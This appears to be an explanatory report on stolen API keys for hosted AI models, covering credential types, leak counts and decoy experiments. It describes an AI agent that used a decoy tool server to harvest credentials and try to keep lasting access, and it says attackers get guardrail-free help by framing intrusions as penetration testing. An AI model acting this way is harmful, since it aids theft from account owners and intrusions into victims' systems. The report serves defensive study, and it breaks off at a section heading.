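# Unauthorised API Access to Hosted Frontier AI Models

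## How hosted models are reached and what a stolen credential gives

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers and that customers use over the internet. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models all reach their customers this way. The customer gets no copy of the model. A program on the customer's side sends text, the company running the model sends text back, and it charges for the amount. To know whom to charge, it needs some proof of who is asking. For many programs that proof is an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account and usually works until someone revokes it. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that one program accepts from another.)

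Unauthorised access means using a hosted model without the permission of the account's owner or of the company selling the access. An intruder with a working credential can send ordinary requests without needing to attack the computers that run the model.

### One request, from the program to the bill

Suppose an insurer has a program that summarises claims with Claude. The program sends each claim over an encrypted connection to an endpoint, the network address that accepts requests for the model. Anthropic's *API overview* lists the labelled information sent with each claim: the credential, the interface version, the content format and, for some keys, the ID of a workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's account.

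Anthropic's servers look up which organisation the credential belongs to. They return an error if the key has expired or if the request is for a workspace outside the key's permissions. On a cloud platform, where a cloud company serves models to its own customers, the company's permission system makes these checks. Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a separate permission for calling models with an API key. An administrator can therefore block a given user or program from using such keys, as AWS's *API keys* explains.

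A request that passes still has to fit within the account's rate limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists per-minute limits on requests, input text and output text. The allowance refills continuously instead of resetting each minute. A separate spending cap stops service for the rest of the month once the account has spent a set amount.

Then the text goes to the model, often with software screening both the prompt and the answer. AWS states in its guide to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock that the customer pays nothing if the screening blocks a prompt before the model starts. If it cuts off an answer midway, the customer is charged for what the model had produced by then. Misuse monitoring, which checks requests and answers for prohibited use, can also take place afterwards. Anthropic classes some Claude models as Covered Models, which have extra rules on data retention, safety review and access.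 AWS (2026) notes that these rules apply wherever the models are sold. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* that, under these rules, Amazon may keep prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS for up to 30 days and have its staff review them.

The insurer's program receives the answer with an ID for the request and the IDs of the organisation and workspace it counted against. Cloud providers also keep logs. AWS records every call in a service named CloudTrail but leaves out the key itself, so someone who steals the log doesn't get working keys. An investigator therefore starts from the identity behind the key and has to infer from other details, such as the time and the pattern of use, whether the rightful owner was calling.

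Sellers bill for hosted models by the token, a chunk of text that in English is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. They charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes and which cost more. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's leading model. Gemini 4 Carbon has cost $4 and $20 since a half-price offer ended on 30 November, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. Models also write out reasoning that the customer may never read, and Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* states that those tokens are billed too.

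At Fable's prices, summarising a 10,000-token insurance claim in 1,000 tokens costs 12 cents, but accounts allow far more use than that. On Anthropic's highest standard tier, the limits for Fable models are 4 million input and 800,000 output tokens a minute. Using all of that at list price would cost $64 a minute, or about $92,000 a day, and would reach the tier's monthly cap of $200,000 in a little over two days. The lowest of the three standard tiers has a cap of $500. Two keys that look alike can therefore be worth very different amounts to a thief, depending on the accounts behind them.

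### Credentials, and why they work for a thief

An API key is the simplest credential and the easiest to misuse. The *Tutorial* from SPIRL, a vendor of identity software, compares it to a password that works for anyone who has it. The technical term is a bearer credential. By default, the server checks only that the key is valid, not who sent it. Customers can add further checks, such as accepting a key only from certain network addresses, but they have to choose to do so.

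How long a stolen key stays useful depends on settings its owner picked when creating it. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists key lifetimes from three hours to forever. It also describes an older type of key that belongs to a workspace rather than to a person or program, so it keeps working after the employee who made it leaves the company. Newer keys act as a named user or service account (an identity for a program) and stop working when the organisation removes that user or account.

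Cloud accounts have their own, older credential, the cloud access key. According to Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, this was the only way for a program to prove its identity when AWS launched two decades ago. The key comes with a secret, which the program never sends but uses to compute a signature on each request for the cloud to check. Intercepting a request therefore doesn't reveal the secret, but anyone who copies the secret out of a file can sign any request. A stolen cloud access key may also give access to far more than a model, since the thief can read databases and start servers if the key's owner has permission to do so.

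A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program or person takes on temporarily. The cloud provider issues short-lived credentials for the role, so the role doesn't need a permanent secret. An intruder who controls the program can still take those credentials, but has to keep getting new ones as they expire.

Short-lived tokens extend this idea to the model developers' own services. (The word "token" is unlucky here. These tokens are credentials and have nothing to do with the units of text on the bill.) Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* sets out the exchange:

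1. An identity service that the customer already runs or trusts gives the program a signed statement of which program it is.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the contents with rules the customer has set.
3. Anthropic returns an access token that lasts between one minute and 24 hours, by default one hour, and the program fetches a new one before it runs out.

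The access token is still a bearer credential, so a thief who gets it in its first minute has most of an hour to use it. Once it expires, old copies no longer work, whereas a key that someone pasted into a file last year may still work today. Bedrock also offers a short-term key, which lasts up to 12 hours. AWS notes on its security blog that this key inherits all the permissions of the identity that created it, which may extend beyond Bedrock.

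People, unlike programs, mostly use login sessions. They sign in through a browser or a command-line tool and stay signed in for a time. A stolen session is useful partly because the thief can use it to create other credentials. For example, anyone signed in to the Bedrock console with the right permissions can generate a long-term key that keeps working after the session ends.

### What the thief has, and what stays behind

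A thief with a stolen key can use the model while the customer is billed and the requests appear under the customer's name. Appearing to be the customer may matter more to the thief than avoiding the bill, because it gives access to people whom the developer has banned or who live where it does not sell. The thief also benefits from the account's reputation. Anthropic starts some new accounts on lower limits to guard against fraud, and a thief using a key from an old, busy account avoids that waiting period.

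Some models are available only to approved customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A working credential stolen from a vetted organisation could give a thief access to a model they could not buy. The thief may also be able to take the victim's own data. Anthropic's service lets customers store files for use in later requests, and a key with access to a workspace can be used for more than generating answers.

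A stolen credential does not give the thief the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced and that the model needs to run. The weights stay on the operator's machines, which is the main difference between unauthorised API access and theft of a model. Without them, the thief can't run the model at home or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and loses access as soon as someone revokes the credential. However, with enough answers from a strong model, someone can train a weaker one to imitate it, a practice known as distillation. The imitation is not a copy, but the thief can keep using it after the credential is revoked. Microsoft (2026) mentions that Anthropic built safeguards against distillation into Fable 5.2.

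### Four routes in

Using a stolen credential to access a hosted model is called LLMjacking. Sysdig's *What is LLMjacking?* (2026) traces the term to an intrusion that the security company found in April 2024. A key leaks in published code, or an intruder copies it from a server or laptop, and the customer finds out from the bill or a warning. The remedy is to revoke the credential and find out how it was exposed.

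Many organisations route their staff's requests to hosted models through their own software, which attaches the organisation's API key. If that software accepts requests from the whole internet and doesn't authenticate callers, anyone can use the models through it without stealing or seeing the key. Replacing the key doesn't stop this, because the software will attach the new one.

When someone opens an account by fraud, the credential is genuine, but the account holder has lied to the company selling access about their identity, location, means of payment or purpose. No customer has lost anything, so none will report an unexpected bill. Detection therefore depends on checks at sign-up and later monitoring for misuse.

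Insiders and contractors already have some authorised access. An employee may use a work account for a private business, or a contractor may pass a login to a friend. These requests are hard to pick out in a log because the login and permissions are valid, even though the purpose is not allowed.

These routes overlap in practice. A contractor's credential may be stolen, and someone who sells access may hold both fraudulent accounts and stolen keys. Considering the routes separately is still useful because a control that closes one can leave the others open. Short-lived tokens, for example, greatly reduce the risk from old leaked keys but don't stop a customer who gave false information when signing up.

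### The companies in between

The customer pays for access and holds the credential. A cloud platform, a gateway, a reseller, or several of these in a row may sit between the customer and the developer that trained the model.

A gateway is software that an organisation runs to send requests to several model providers, and it stores the keys for them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works, calling it a router. The gateway gives each user a key that it generates itself. For each request, it checks that key, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's real credential, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the tokens. Users never have to handle the real keys. But the gateway has to decrypt each request to pass it on, so whoever controls the gateway can read and alter every prompt and answer.

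Resellers sell access through accounts or keys they control, and some do so openly. OpenRouter, for example, offers OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* through two providers under a single OpenRouter account. Other resellers sell access they had no right to. In either case, many people unknown to the developer can be using one account.

The number of official sellers has also grown. As of late 2026, the main models are on sale here:

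| Models | The developer's own service | Cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude API | Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry |
| GPT | OpenAI API | Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock |
| Gemini | Gemini API | Google Cloud, Oracle's cloud |

OpenAI's models only recently became generally available on Amazon Bedrock, a month after OpenAI revised an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). By September, the gap between releases on the two companies' clouds had shrunk to days. Microsoft announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Sweetman and Moneypenny, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and AWS announced its general availability on Bedrock on 8 September (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

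The company that sells access to a model does not always run it. Oracle sells Gemini, but the models run on Google's servers, according to TechRadar's *Oracle can now sell Gemini models following major Google Cloud deal*. Anthropic runs the Claude models that Microsoft sells in Foundry, while AWS runs the ones on Bedrock.

### Who has to guard what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a rule they call shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings, machines, networks and service software it runs. The customer protects what it controls, including its data, its users' permissions and its credentials. Under this rule, the customer is responsible for a key that leaks from its code and is billed for the resulting charges.

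The rule is meant for two parties, but hosted models often involve three. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, for example, AWS handles login, permissions and billing, while Anthropic runs the model, sets the rate limits and processes the text. On Bedrock, AWS does all of this. The customer has nearly the same responsibilities on both services, which are to decide who may call the model and to keep credentials secret. But the customer is often badly placed to notice a theft, because the signs may be in the prompts, which the operator can monitor, or in a sudden change in spending, which the billing company sees first.

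Evidence about how often unauthorised access happens comes from counts of leaked keys, decoy keys that researchers plant for thieves to find, investigations of intrusions, court records, company disclosures, tests of controls and comparisons of cloud providers' documents. Thieves and illicit resellers hide what they do, so each source is incomplete. A count of leaked keys doesn't show who used them, decoy keys attract only the thieves who fall for them, and investigators, courts and companies know only about the cases that somebody noticed. Tests and documents describe the defences but don't show how often attackers get past them.

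## Counts of exposed keys in code, apps and web pages

An API key is a piece of text, so copies can end up in code that a programmer publishes, a script that a web page loads, or a phone app. Researchers and security companies use software to search large amounts of public material for these copies. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, and the software looks for that prefix followed by the right number of characters. If a service's keys have no distinctive format, the software can only estimate whether a string is a key from its length, how random it looks and the words around it.

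A match may be an example from a manual, a revoked key, or a string that was never a key. To check whether a key works, researchers can send the service a harmless request that requires a login, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the service accepts the request, the key is valid. Some published counts include this test, but others mostly don't and so may include many matches that aren't valid keys.

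### How wrong a detector can be

Docker Hub is a public library of Docker images, packages in which developers distribute a program with everything it needs to run. For *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz scanned the 52,895 images with the widest reach, counting downloads of each image and of other images that build on it. They searched for secrets with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner from Truffle Security with more than 700 detectors. It flagged at least one secret in 76.9% of the images and produced 4.9 million hits in total.

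The researchers drew 1,100 hits at random and classified each one by hand. Only three looked like real credentials: a key for an application's service account, a key that a server uses to identify itself, and an access token that a program had written into its log. The other 1,097, or 99.7%, were not credentials, so the share of the most important Docker Hub images with hits, three quarters, overstates how many leak credentials. About 60% of the false hits were operating-system data and package checksums, which are strings that software uses to check that a file is intact. The rest included test data, placeholders and examples from documentation. The hits for private keys came almost entirely from the test files of encryption software, which contain dummy keys on purpose.

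Allowing for sampling error, between about 5,000 and 40,000 of the 4.9 million hits were plausible credentials. That range can't be converted into a share of images because the hits were spread too unevenly, with a median of 13 per image and nearly 20,000 in one. Plausible credentials aren't necessarily valid, and only 2,209 hits passed TruffleHog's own live check. Kapelinski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Markus Dahlmanns and colleagues that found validated secrets in 8.5% of a different sample of images.

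### Keys on live web pages

The error rate depends heavily on which service's keys the scanner is looking for. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, ran the same scanner over the landing pages of about ten million websites, using a crawl from September 2025. They then tested the candidates for 14 services. Of roughly 2 million candidates, 1,748 were valid keys. These are five of the services:

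| Service | Candidates | Valid keys |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 1.9 million | 119 |
| Cloudflare (web infrastructure) | 45,046 | 20 |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 |
| Telegram (messaging) | 219 | 186 |

The GitHub detector accepts any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, so it also matches the many tracking IDs and file fingerprints on the web that have the same form. OpenAI's keys have a distinctive format, and Demir and colleagues found that the rejected OpenAI candidates were well-formed keys that had stopped working before the test.

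The 181 working OpenAI keys appeared on 256 sites, or about one site in 40,000. OpenAI was the only one of the 14 services whose main business is AI models. Some of the valid AWS, Azure and Alibaba keys may also have given access to models, but the test showed only that the keys worked. The total is a lower bound, since the researchers checked only landing pages and the scanner can miss keys that a site stores in pieces or encrypted.

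The crawl recorded each page as a browser loads it, including its scripts. JavaScript files contained 84% of the exposures, while the HTML that a site sends first contained only 5%. Many of the JavaScript files were bundles, which a build tool makes by merging a site's scripts into one file. The programmer's code may contain only the name of a setting, with the key stored elsewhere. The build tool can replace that name with the key and so publish it, and a scan of the source code would not detect the problem. One site owner told the researchers that a developer had referred to an internal Cloudflare token by a name beginning with "PUBLIC", so the build tool had treated the token as public.

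The team traced the keys through older crawls and found that they had stayed online for 12 months on average. It then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, half of the exposures had disappeared from the pages, and exposures of OpenAI keys had fallen more than most, from 153 to 44. But owners had revoked only about 26% of the working keys. Deleting a key from a page does not remove copies that people have already made or that web archives have kept.

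### Keys inside phone apps

App developers also often remove a secret from later versions of an app but forget to revoke it, according to the University of Vienna. The finding comes from a 2025 paper by David Schmidt, Sebastian Schrittwieser and Edgar Weippl, who analysed 10,331 Android and iOS apps.

A chatbot app is safer if the API key stays on the developer's own server and the app sends its requests there. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, tested how iPhone apps handle this. Apple encrypts apps, which makes their code hard to search, so the team recorded what the apps sent. Testers opened each app on a phone whose traffic passed through a computer that could decrypt it, and typed a set prompt. The researchers' software later repeated the recorded request once with a different harmless message, and they counted the app as exploitable if an answer came back.

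That happened with 282 of 444 apps, or 64%. The figure covers three quite different situations:

- In 54 apps, the request contained the model provider's own key. OpenAI accounted for 42 of these and Google's Gemini for seven.
- In 92 apps, the request went to a server that asked for no credential at all, so anyone who knew the address could use the model.
- In 136 apps, the request contained a token for the developer's server, and the token still worked when the researchers sent it again.

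The last group is the weakest evidence of a leak, because the testers were reusing tokens that the servers had issued to their own phones, and most apps that recognise their users have to send a similar token. The reuse shows that a person could use the model outside the app, perhaps heavily, so Gao and colleagues class these cases as having limited exploitability. Without them, the total is 146 apps, or about a third. Apps that sent a provider's key make up 12%.

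The paper also gives 26%, and an earlier poster by Gao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gives 25.6%. These lower figures seem to come from dividing by all 1,092 apps that the team sampled, including hundreds that testers could not open or use without paying, or that had no visible AI feature. For measuring how often AI apps leak, 444 is the better base, although it covers only free apps in the US store. The true rate could be higher, because the team could not read the traffic of 85 apps.

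The researchers notified the developers and repeated the requests 90 days later. Only 66 apps (23%) still returned an answer, although the abstract describes 72% as still exploitable. Most of the others had become unreachable or returned errors. The abstract counts the remaining 28%, or 78 apps, as fixed, but 51 of these were rejecting tokens that had expired in the meantime, which they might have done without any fix. The other 27 were clearly repaired, with 15 keys revoked and 12 servers now requiring a login. One token that still worked was valid for 100 years, and one server accepted a one-hour token 128 days after it expired.

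Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) found in *LM-Scout* that all 22 Android keyboard apps that used one supplier's software were exploitable because of keys stored in the apps themselves. The supplier's sample code put the key there, and developers had copied that code, often without knowing that the key gave access to a language model.

### Keys in public code

By far the largest count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, monitors new code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. It counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code in 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024.

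GitGuardian's count is not limited to working keys to hosted models. The company counts matches in easily recognised formats without checking their validity, but where a detector often raises false alarms, it counts a secret only if it was valid when it first appeared. In configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, it found 24,008 secrets and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked. The share of AI keys in general that work could be quite different, since those files also hold database passwords and other credentials.

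"AI services" is also a broad category. GitGuardian found more than 130,000 leaked keys for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 113,000 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 6,273 for the model developer xAI. GitGuardian's discussion of AI leaks also covers search services, voice agents and tools for tracking experiments. Many of these would not interest a thief who wants free use of a frontier model.

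Some of the 81% growth reflects more code. Public commits, the batches of changes that programmers publish, rose by 43%, so the number of AI secrets per commit rose by about 27%. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, and notes that the new detectors can attribute secrets it would previously have classed as generic. The company reprocessed its data back to 2021 to keep the years comparable, but the growth rate is still less reliable than it looks.

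Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a search of 224 million public code repositories, using a snapshot that closed in August 2025. The company tested the possible credentials it found in July 2026, and 543,699 still worked, across all kinds of services. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days. The snapshot holds only the current version of each repository's main branch, so the scan missed keys that developers had deleted but that remained readable in the repository's history.

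GitHub's push protection feature stops programmers from publishing credentials it recognises. Truffle Security estimates that it roughly halves the rate at which those credentials reach public code, but 51.8% of the working credentials had formats it doesn't recognise. New AI companies are especially exposed. GitGuardian cites the DeepSeek keys as an example of what leaks before protection covers a new provider.

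Exposed keys have also been found outside GitHub. Jungco (2026) reported in *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Keys Exposed on Gitee* that a scan of the Chinese code-hosting site found working keys for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and other services. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials* that another search found active OpenAI and AWS credentials.

### How a harmless key became a Gemini key

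Google's keys did not fit the assumption behind all of these scans, that a key either is a secret or isn't. For years, Google used one key format for two purposes. With Google Maps, the key mainly identified which customer's project to bill, and Google instructed developers to paste it into the public code of their web pages. With other services, the same kind of key could give access to private data. By default, a new key worked for every service switched on in the project.

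Suppose a restaurant put a map on its website in 2022, with the key in the page as Google instructed. Three years later, an employee switches on the Gemini API in the same project. The key on the website now works for Gemini, although nobody has changed the page. Anyone who copies it can run up charges, use up the restaurant's quota and read files the restaurant has stored through the Gemini API. Leon described this problem for Truffle Security in February 2026 in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, and noted that Google did not warn key owners of the change.

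Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working Google keys that gave access to Gemini. The owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers used it to retrieve a list of Gemini models.

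The count of 2,863 keys is probably low. Demir and colleagues point out that scans of Common Crawl miss keys that a page loads after its first response, and such keys made up nearly all of those in their own study. Google was not among the 14 services they studied, so the 2,863 keys are in addition to the 1,748 they found.

According to Leon, Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and Google replied four days later that the keys were behaving as intended. Truffle Security then sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December, Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys, and by 12 December it had begun to block exposed keys from accessing Gemini. PPC Land (2026) also reported that Google dismissed the finding before it began to fix the problem.

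The deeper fix came later, with Gemini rejecting unrestricted keys from 19 June 2026, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). Google planned to stop accepting all keys of the old type by September and replace them with a new type that works only for Gemini by default. In the meantime, one developer had reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours on Reddit, and another had told Truffle Security of a $1 million bill. These are the victims' own figures, and nobody has matched them to keys in the scan.

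### What a count leaves out

A validity test shows that a stranger could have used a key, but not whether anyone did. Some working keys are also of little use to a thief. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact, and one site owner told Demir and colleagues that its public AWS key could only add records to a single data stream. A key may also fail the test because its owner noticed the abuse and revoked it. The number of stolen keys could therefore be higher or lower than the number of valid ones. Decoy keys are a better way to learn whether thieves pick up leaked keys, and how quickly.

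Public scans also miss leaks in private places, which may be more serious. GitGuardian found a secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitors, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. Of the leaks its customers dealt with, 28% were entirely outside code, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools. The company also analysed what the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 developers' machines and build servers, and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked.

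People now also paste credentials into AI prompts. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, describes 26 million prompts that his company logged from users of its security tool. The users, many of them security professionals, routinely included live credentials even though they knew the company kept the logs.

GitGuardian and Truffle Security sell products that find leaked secrets, so they benefit from alarming numbers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) keeps vendors' measurements separate from peer-reviewed research and uses them only as evidence that many credentials are already exposed. That seems a reasonable way to treat GitGuardian's figure of 1.27 million. The academic researchers have less commercial interest in high counts, but their studies aren't fully independent of the vendors, since the web and Docker Hub teams both relied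 on Truffle Security's scanner and would miss whatever it misses. The Google count was checked in a way that most vendor figures aren't, because the company that issued the keys received the whole list and acted on it.

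## Decoy experiments that follow a leaked key

In a decoy experiment, researchers create an API key or a cloud access key, leave it where a careless programmer might, and log every request made with it. No real program uses the key, so anyone who does must have found it where the researchers put it. The log therefore shows whether strangers use leaked keys, how soon they start and what they request.

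How much the researchers learn depends on how much they let the thief do. With a working key that has a small balance, they can see what a thief does with a model, but they pay for the usage. A canary credential costs almost nothing. The cloud provider accepts it as genuine but refuses nearly everything the thief tries, and the attempt triggers an alert. A honeypot is a fake server that logs what visitors send, and it can hand out decoy keys or imitate a model. Researchers can also put decoy secrets in prompts to catch resellers who misuse their customers' text.

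### Keys in 300 Docker images

Markus Dahlmanns and colleagues found 3,158 API secrets and 52,107 private keys in public Docker images and private registries (*Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, 2023). To learn who looks for such secrets, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 copies of the official image of the nginx web server over four months. The copies were on eight public registries, including Docker Hub, Amazon ECR and Red Hat Quay, and each contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic (Markovic, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*, 2026).

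The researchers didn't advertise the images. The AWS keys still received more than 140,000 calls from more than 5,000 internet addresses, and strangers spent the entire balance behind the OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

The first round used 100 images, all on Docker Hub. Bots tried half of the AWS keys within 51 seconds, and the fastest took 7.86 seconds. They had tried 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15 minutes. Docker Hub's download counter runs five to six minutes late, so an owner watching it would usually see the first download only after someone had tried the key.

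Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis worked out from the traffic how the bots probably do this. A bot watches for newly published images and reads each one's build history, which shows which parts are likely to contain credentials. It downloads only those parts and searches them for strings that look like keys, all within a few seconds. The images also contained hidden callbacks to alert the researchers if anyone built a container from an image, ran it or opened a command line inside it. None went off in the first round and only three did in the second round of 200 images, so the visitors were evidently not downloading the images to run a web server.

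Almost every bot then queried AWS to find out which account the key belonged to, the same test that researchers use. The false alarms that made Kapelinski and colleagues' count of Docker secrets unreliable matter little to a thief, because a bot can test every candidate this way and keep the ones that work.

About half of the addresses sent nothing beyond that question. Some of them may belong to security companies and academics, who test keys in the same way, and one operator can rent many addresses, so the figure of 5,000 isn't a count of thieves.

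The researchers concluded that "publication and compromise are, for practical purposes, the same event." That is a fair summary of the first round for AWS keys on Docker Hub, all of which were used within 15 minutes. But the first call was usually only a check, and the timings are for cloud keys, which thieves treated differently from AI keys.

### Checking, waiting and draining

The OpenAI keys received small bursts of requests after each new batch of images and then nothing for several weeks. About a month after the last batch, one key received 143 requests in less than 24 hours, which used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. After the researchers updated the images on the eighth day, the Anthropic keys lost their whole balance in a single day.

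Those 143 requests averaged about 126,000 input tokens each, roughly the length of a novel. Testing a key takes far less text, but programs that work through large documents or software projects do send prompts of this size. Someone was therefore probably using the model for real work, although the token count doesn't show what kind. At the list price of OpenAI's leading model, the total of 18 million input tokens would cost $144.

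Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis call the sequence validate, wait, exploit. They speculate that the collectors check the keys and sell them, and that the keys then sit idle until a buyer uses them. This fits the long silence and the sudden heavy use. However, a thief who collects keys for personal use might also save each one until the previous key runs out, or wait in the hope that the owner has stopped watching. A decoy key records only requests, so it cannot show whether a sale took place. Even a new IP address when the heavy use begins would be weak evidence of a sale, since thieves change machines anyway.

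Whatever its cause, the delay between someone checking a leaked key and draining the account gives the owner a chance to respond. A few unexplained requests on a quiet account may be the only warning. The delay was weeks for the OpenAI keys and days at most for the Anthropic keys, so it would be unwise to count on a long one.

In the second round, the researchers limited what some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys could do. Nobody used a restricted key to make a call that consumed tokens. The researchers infer that the scanners can tell restricted keys from unrestricted ones, presumably with a quick check like the one for AWS keys. This result is encouraging for anyone who restricts a key, but it doesn't prove that restrictions deter thieves. Draining was rare even among the unrestricted keys, so the restricted ones may have avoided it partly by chance.

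In the second round, the researchers also gave some images meaningless names and others names that hinted at sensitive systems, such as a store of classified rules. On Docker Hub, the sensitive-sounding images drew more than twice as many downloads per image as the others. Bots apparently download nearly everything, but some people or programs also choose images by name.

### Ten seconds to Amazon Bedrock

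An AWS key can be worth stealing for many reasons, and in the Stony Brook study the first calls made with a leaked key usually showed only that a bot had checked it. In late August 2026, a different set of decoys caught a thief who went straight for AI models. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes honeypots he runs with Glenn Thorpe. They were set up to look like ordinary machines with settings files carelessly left online. The files contained canary credentials for AWS.

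On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from one of these fake workstations. Ten seconds later, it used them to make 19 calls to Amazon Bedrock, all to Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest generative model. AWS refused every call. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another credential and tried the same model once, again ten seconds later. In six days, the operator used machines rented from Google Cloud to collect more than 50 sets of credentials.

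The operator's script also requested the files in which Claude Desktop, Cursor and other AI tools store their credentials. It disguised its requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot. Website owners often let such crawlers through, but they can detect the disguise by checking whether a request comes from an IP address that the company has published.

Nobody would choose Nova Micro for its abilities, so hrbrmstr offers three other explanations: the thief was testing the credentials before selling them, wanted a large volume of cheap output, or was using the model call to find out what else each credential allowed. The canaries can't show which is right, because AWS refused the calls and the thief couldn't go further. hrbrmstr also can't tell whether one person controlled all the machines or several people shared a script.

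Another operator took credentials from the same honeypots but showed no interest in models. That operator's machines made 34 calls in one second to check whether the credentials could send bulk email and text messages. Thefts of cloud keys are therefore a poor measure of demand for stolen AI access.

Two other decoys recorded similar speeds. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that six apparently independent operators took AWS keys from a fake AI server over five days in May. They tested most of the keys against AWS in under 90 seconds. In December, Amazon published a test that used a fake Model Context Protocol server, which seemed to offer tools for retrieving credentials. The visitor was an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out each step. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the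 agent picked the right tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions and tested the decoy credentials within ten seconds. The agent then spent the rest of the 12.7-minute attack mapping the account and trying to secure lasting access.

These times look comparable, but they don't all start at the same point:

| Decoy | Clock starts when | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub images (Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis) | the image becomes public | median 51 seconds |
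| Fake AI server (CyberDesserts) | a thief takes the key | mostly under 90 seconds |
| Fake workstations (hrbrmstr) | a thief takes the key | 10 seconds, on two occasions |
| Fake tool server (Faisal) | an agent reads the list of tools | within 10 seconds |

Only the Docker figure includes the time a bot needs to find the key. The others measure how quickly a program tries a key it has just taken, which depends mostly on the program's design, so they can't show that thieves became faster between May and December. At these speeds, a nightly job that replaces old keys runs hours too late to prevent the first use.

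### ARTEX, a hacking tool that needs a model

The agents in Amazon's other major decoy finding ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands that specialised agents carry out with little further human help. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user has to connect it to an external one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

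A developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing. The FBI traces criminal use to at least August. The cases it lists include attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people, and a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that gave intruders a route into more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some cases, intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Autumn-27 took the code down on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained.

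The FBI cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. The later count is of internet addresses, so a console that moved would be counted twice, and some consoles may belong to legitimate testers. Still, the takedown didn't stop the spread. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six established hacking groups, including Salt Typhoon, that it describes as using ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing.

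Most of these users do not rely on the best models. The FBI concluded from attackers' ARTEX installations that Chinese models are the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominates. It says attackers use these models because they are capable enough, cost relatively little, and show no visible guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing. The sample includes only installations that someone managed to examine, and careful attackers may hide theirs better. Still, the finding suggests that better protection of frontier models would have a limited effect here, because an attacker who is content with DeepSeek Flash doesn't need a stolen Claude key and can probably afford to pay for access.

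### Agents that reported to Amazon

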